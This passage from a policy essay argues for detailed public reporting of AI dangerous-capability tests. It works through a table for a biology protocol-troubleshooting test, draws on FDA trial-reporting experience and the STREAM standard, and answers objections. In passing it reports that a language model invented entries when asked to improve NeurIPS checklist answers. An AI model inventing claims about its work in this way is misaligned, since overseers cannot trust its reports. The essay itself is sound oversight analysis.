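| Ability tested | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Ask a biologist whether a harmless sample question tests this |
| Questions | 200, written by eight virologists and kept private | Let a regulator read the full set |
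| Elicitation | Web search allowed, 40 hours spent on instructions | Have another team try to get a higher score |
| Score with safeguards | 12 correct (6%), 170 refusals | Recount from the saved answers |
| Score without refusals | 84 correct on the first attempt (42%, interval 35% to 49%), and 110 in at least one of ten attempts (55%) | Recount from the saved answers |
| Human comparison | 20 virologists, same questions, 45% on average | Inspect the records of the human test |
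| Threshold for concern | 50% on the first attempt, set before testing | Compare with a dated copy that the company gave to an auditor beforehand |
| Tests not reported | Two, with reasons | Compare with records of computer use |

Without these fields, the company could publish only the 6% and call the model safe. The entries show that the low score came from refusals, that the model nearly matched human experts once it stopped refusing, and that it scored above 50% when it could try each question ten times. A reader can then ask why the company set its threshold for a single attempt, when someone trying to misuse the model could keep trying.

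Many of the fields follow STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues provide a template in which a company states once the details that several tests share, then fills in a section for each test. Without the field on unreported tests, a company could run ten tests and document only the three most reassuring. That field is also the hardest to verify, because computing records may not show what a run was for. A regulator might therefore depend on employees to report an omission.

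A company could still invent an entry, as a language model did when researchers had it improve NeurIPS checklist answers. But a false claim of 84 correct answers is easier to disprove than a false claim of "extensive testing", if someone can see the saved answers. That the claim is false should also be easier to prove in court, which matters under laws that punish materially false statements.

Some questions require judgment. The form records that the company spent 40 hours on instructions for the model, but not whether that was enough. It would make more sense for an outside tester to judge this than for the company to assess itself on the form. If the tester scored 60% in the same time, the company's 42% would be a poor guide to the risk.

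### Objections and replies

Detailed reports take time that the company could spend on testing. Reed and colleagues note that companies sometimes test models under significant time pressure before release. The burden would be especially hard on small developers, although the main duties in California and New York apply only to large ones. Writing the report is probably the smaller burden, since according to STREAM a few sentences could satisfy many of its criteria. Recruiting human experts for a comparison or repeating an expensive test costs much more. A reporting rule can avoid requiring this work by letting companies state that they made no comparison.

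Checking that the reports are complete would be affordable. Someone working at the speed of the student in the BMJ Open trial would need about five hours per test to check the 28 STREAM criteria. If companies published 30 reports a year with ten tests each, one full-time person could check them all. Those checks would establish only whether the information was there, and confirming that it was true would take far more work by people whom AI companies also want to hire.

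The FDA's experience shows how enforcement can stall even when a regulator has the legal power to act. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the agency to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors that still refused to comply. FDA (2024) declined to commit to either. It said staff had to read private documents to establish whether the law covered a trial, and that a fine required evidence, witnesses and possibly years of appeals. It preferred to use its limited resources where they would most benefit public health. DeVito and colleagues argue, by contrast, that compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines.

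The FDA's reasons are weaker for AI, because there are far fewer reports to oversee and a missing report is obvious once a model is on sale. A missing report is harder to notice when a company uses a model only internally, since outsiders may not know the model exists. Even a regulator that could easily find a false statement might hesitate to take a wealthy company to court.

A serious objection to full public reports is that they could reveal hazardous details. One reply is to give the full report to a regulator or auditor and a shorter one to the public. Drug regulation already works this way. The FDA says that the results on ClinicalTrials.gov are only a portion of the safety and efficacy data that companies may submit when they apply to sell a drug. The agency also publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves, so the public can at least read the conclusions of reviewers who have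 seen the data.

Confidential reporting is less reliable when the regulator can't block a product. A drug company gives the FDA its data because it can't sell the drug otherwise, whereas the new AI rules mostly require a report without making the company wait for approval. The recipient also needs enough expertise to notice a weak test. Reed and colleagues say that several AI developers already share many details with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes, but argue that more public detail would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods. Since confidential reports can't provide that wider scrutiny, the best compromise is probably STREAM's, in which a company withholds only the dangerous details from the public and shows them to an outside organisation.

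Commercial secrecy is a separate reason for withholding details, although companies can give both reasons at once, as Anthropic did when it defended its redactions. A regulator could accept that the details might help rivals and still insist on seeing them, because a company can show them to a regulator without revealing them to rivals.

A list of required items can also draw effort away from work that isn't on it. The parliamentary committee had asked the British universities only about drug trials on the European register, where their reporting reached 91%. In October 2020 they had posted results for 10.2% of their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. Keestra and colleagues infer that the universities concentrated on what the committee had asked about, though the universities also had no legal duty to post results for many of the other trials. The figures show that the improvement didn't spread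 to those other trials, but not that reporting of them got worse.

An AI company could likewise document its biological tests thoroughly and neglect a risk that the form leaves out. Adding a question about "other risks" would probably help little, because authors answer that kind of open question badly. It might work better for the regulator to choose one or two additional topics each year and announce them after the company has finished its own tests. Companies would then have some reason to look for risks that aren't on the form.

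Finally, a detailed standard may go out of date quickly. Reed and colleagues describe the science of AI evaluations as still emerging, and the first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. CONSORT went 15 years between its last two revisions, which would be far too long for AI. A rule that required a particular test could force companies to keep running it long after every model scored perfectly. The fields in the table are less likely to become outdated, because they cover what the company did and don't prescribe which test to use.

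Vague rules also cause problems, however. For almost a decade after Congress passed FDAAA, sponsors and researchers disagreed about which trials it covered, so even measuring compliance was hard. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by specifying in law who must report, to whom and by when, and letting an agency revise the list of fields every year.
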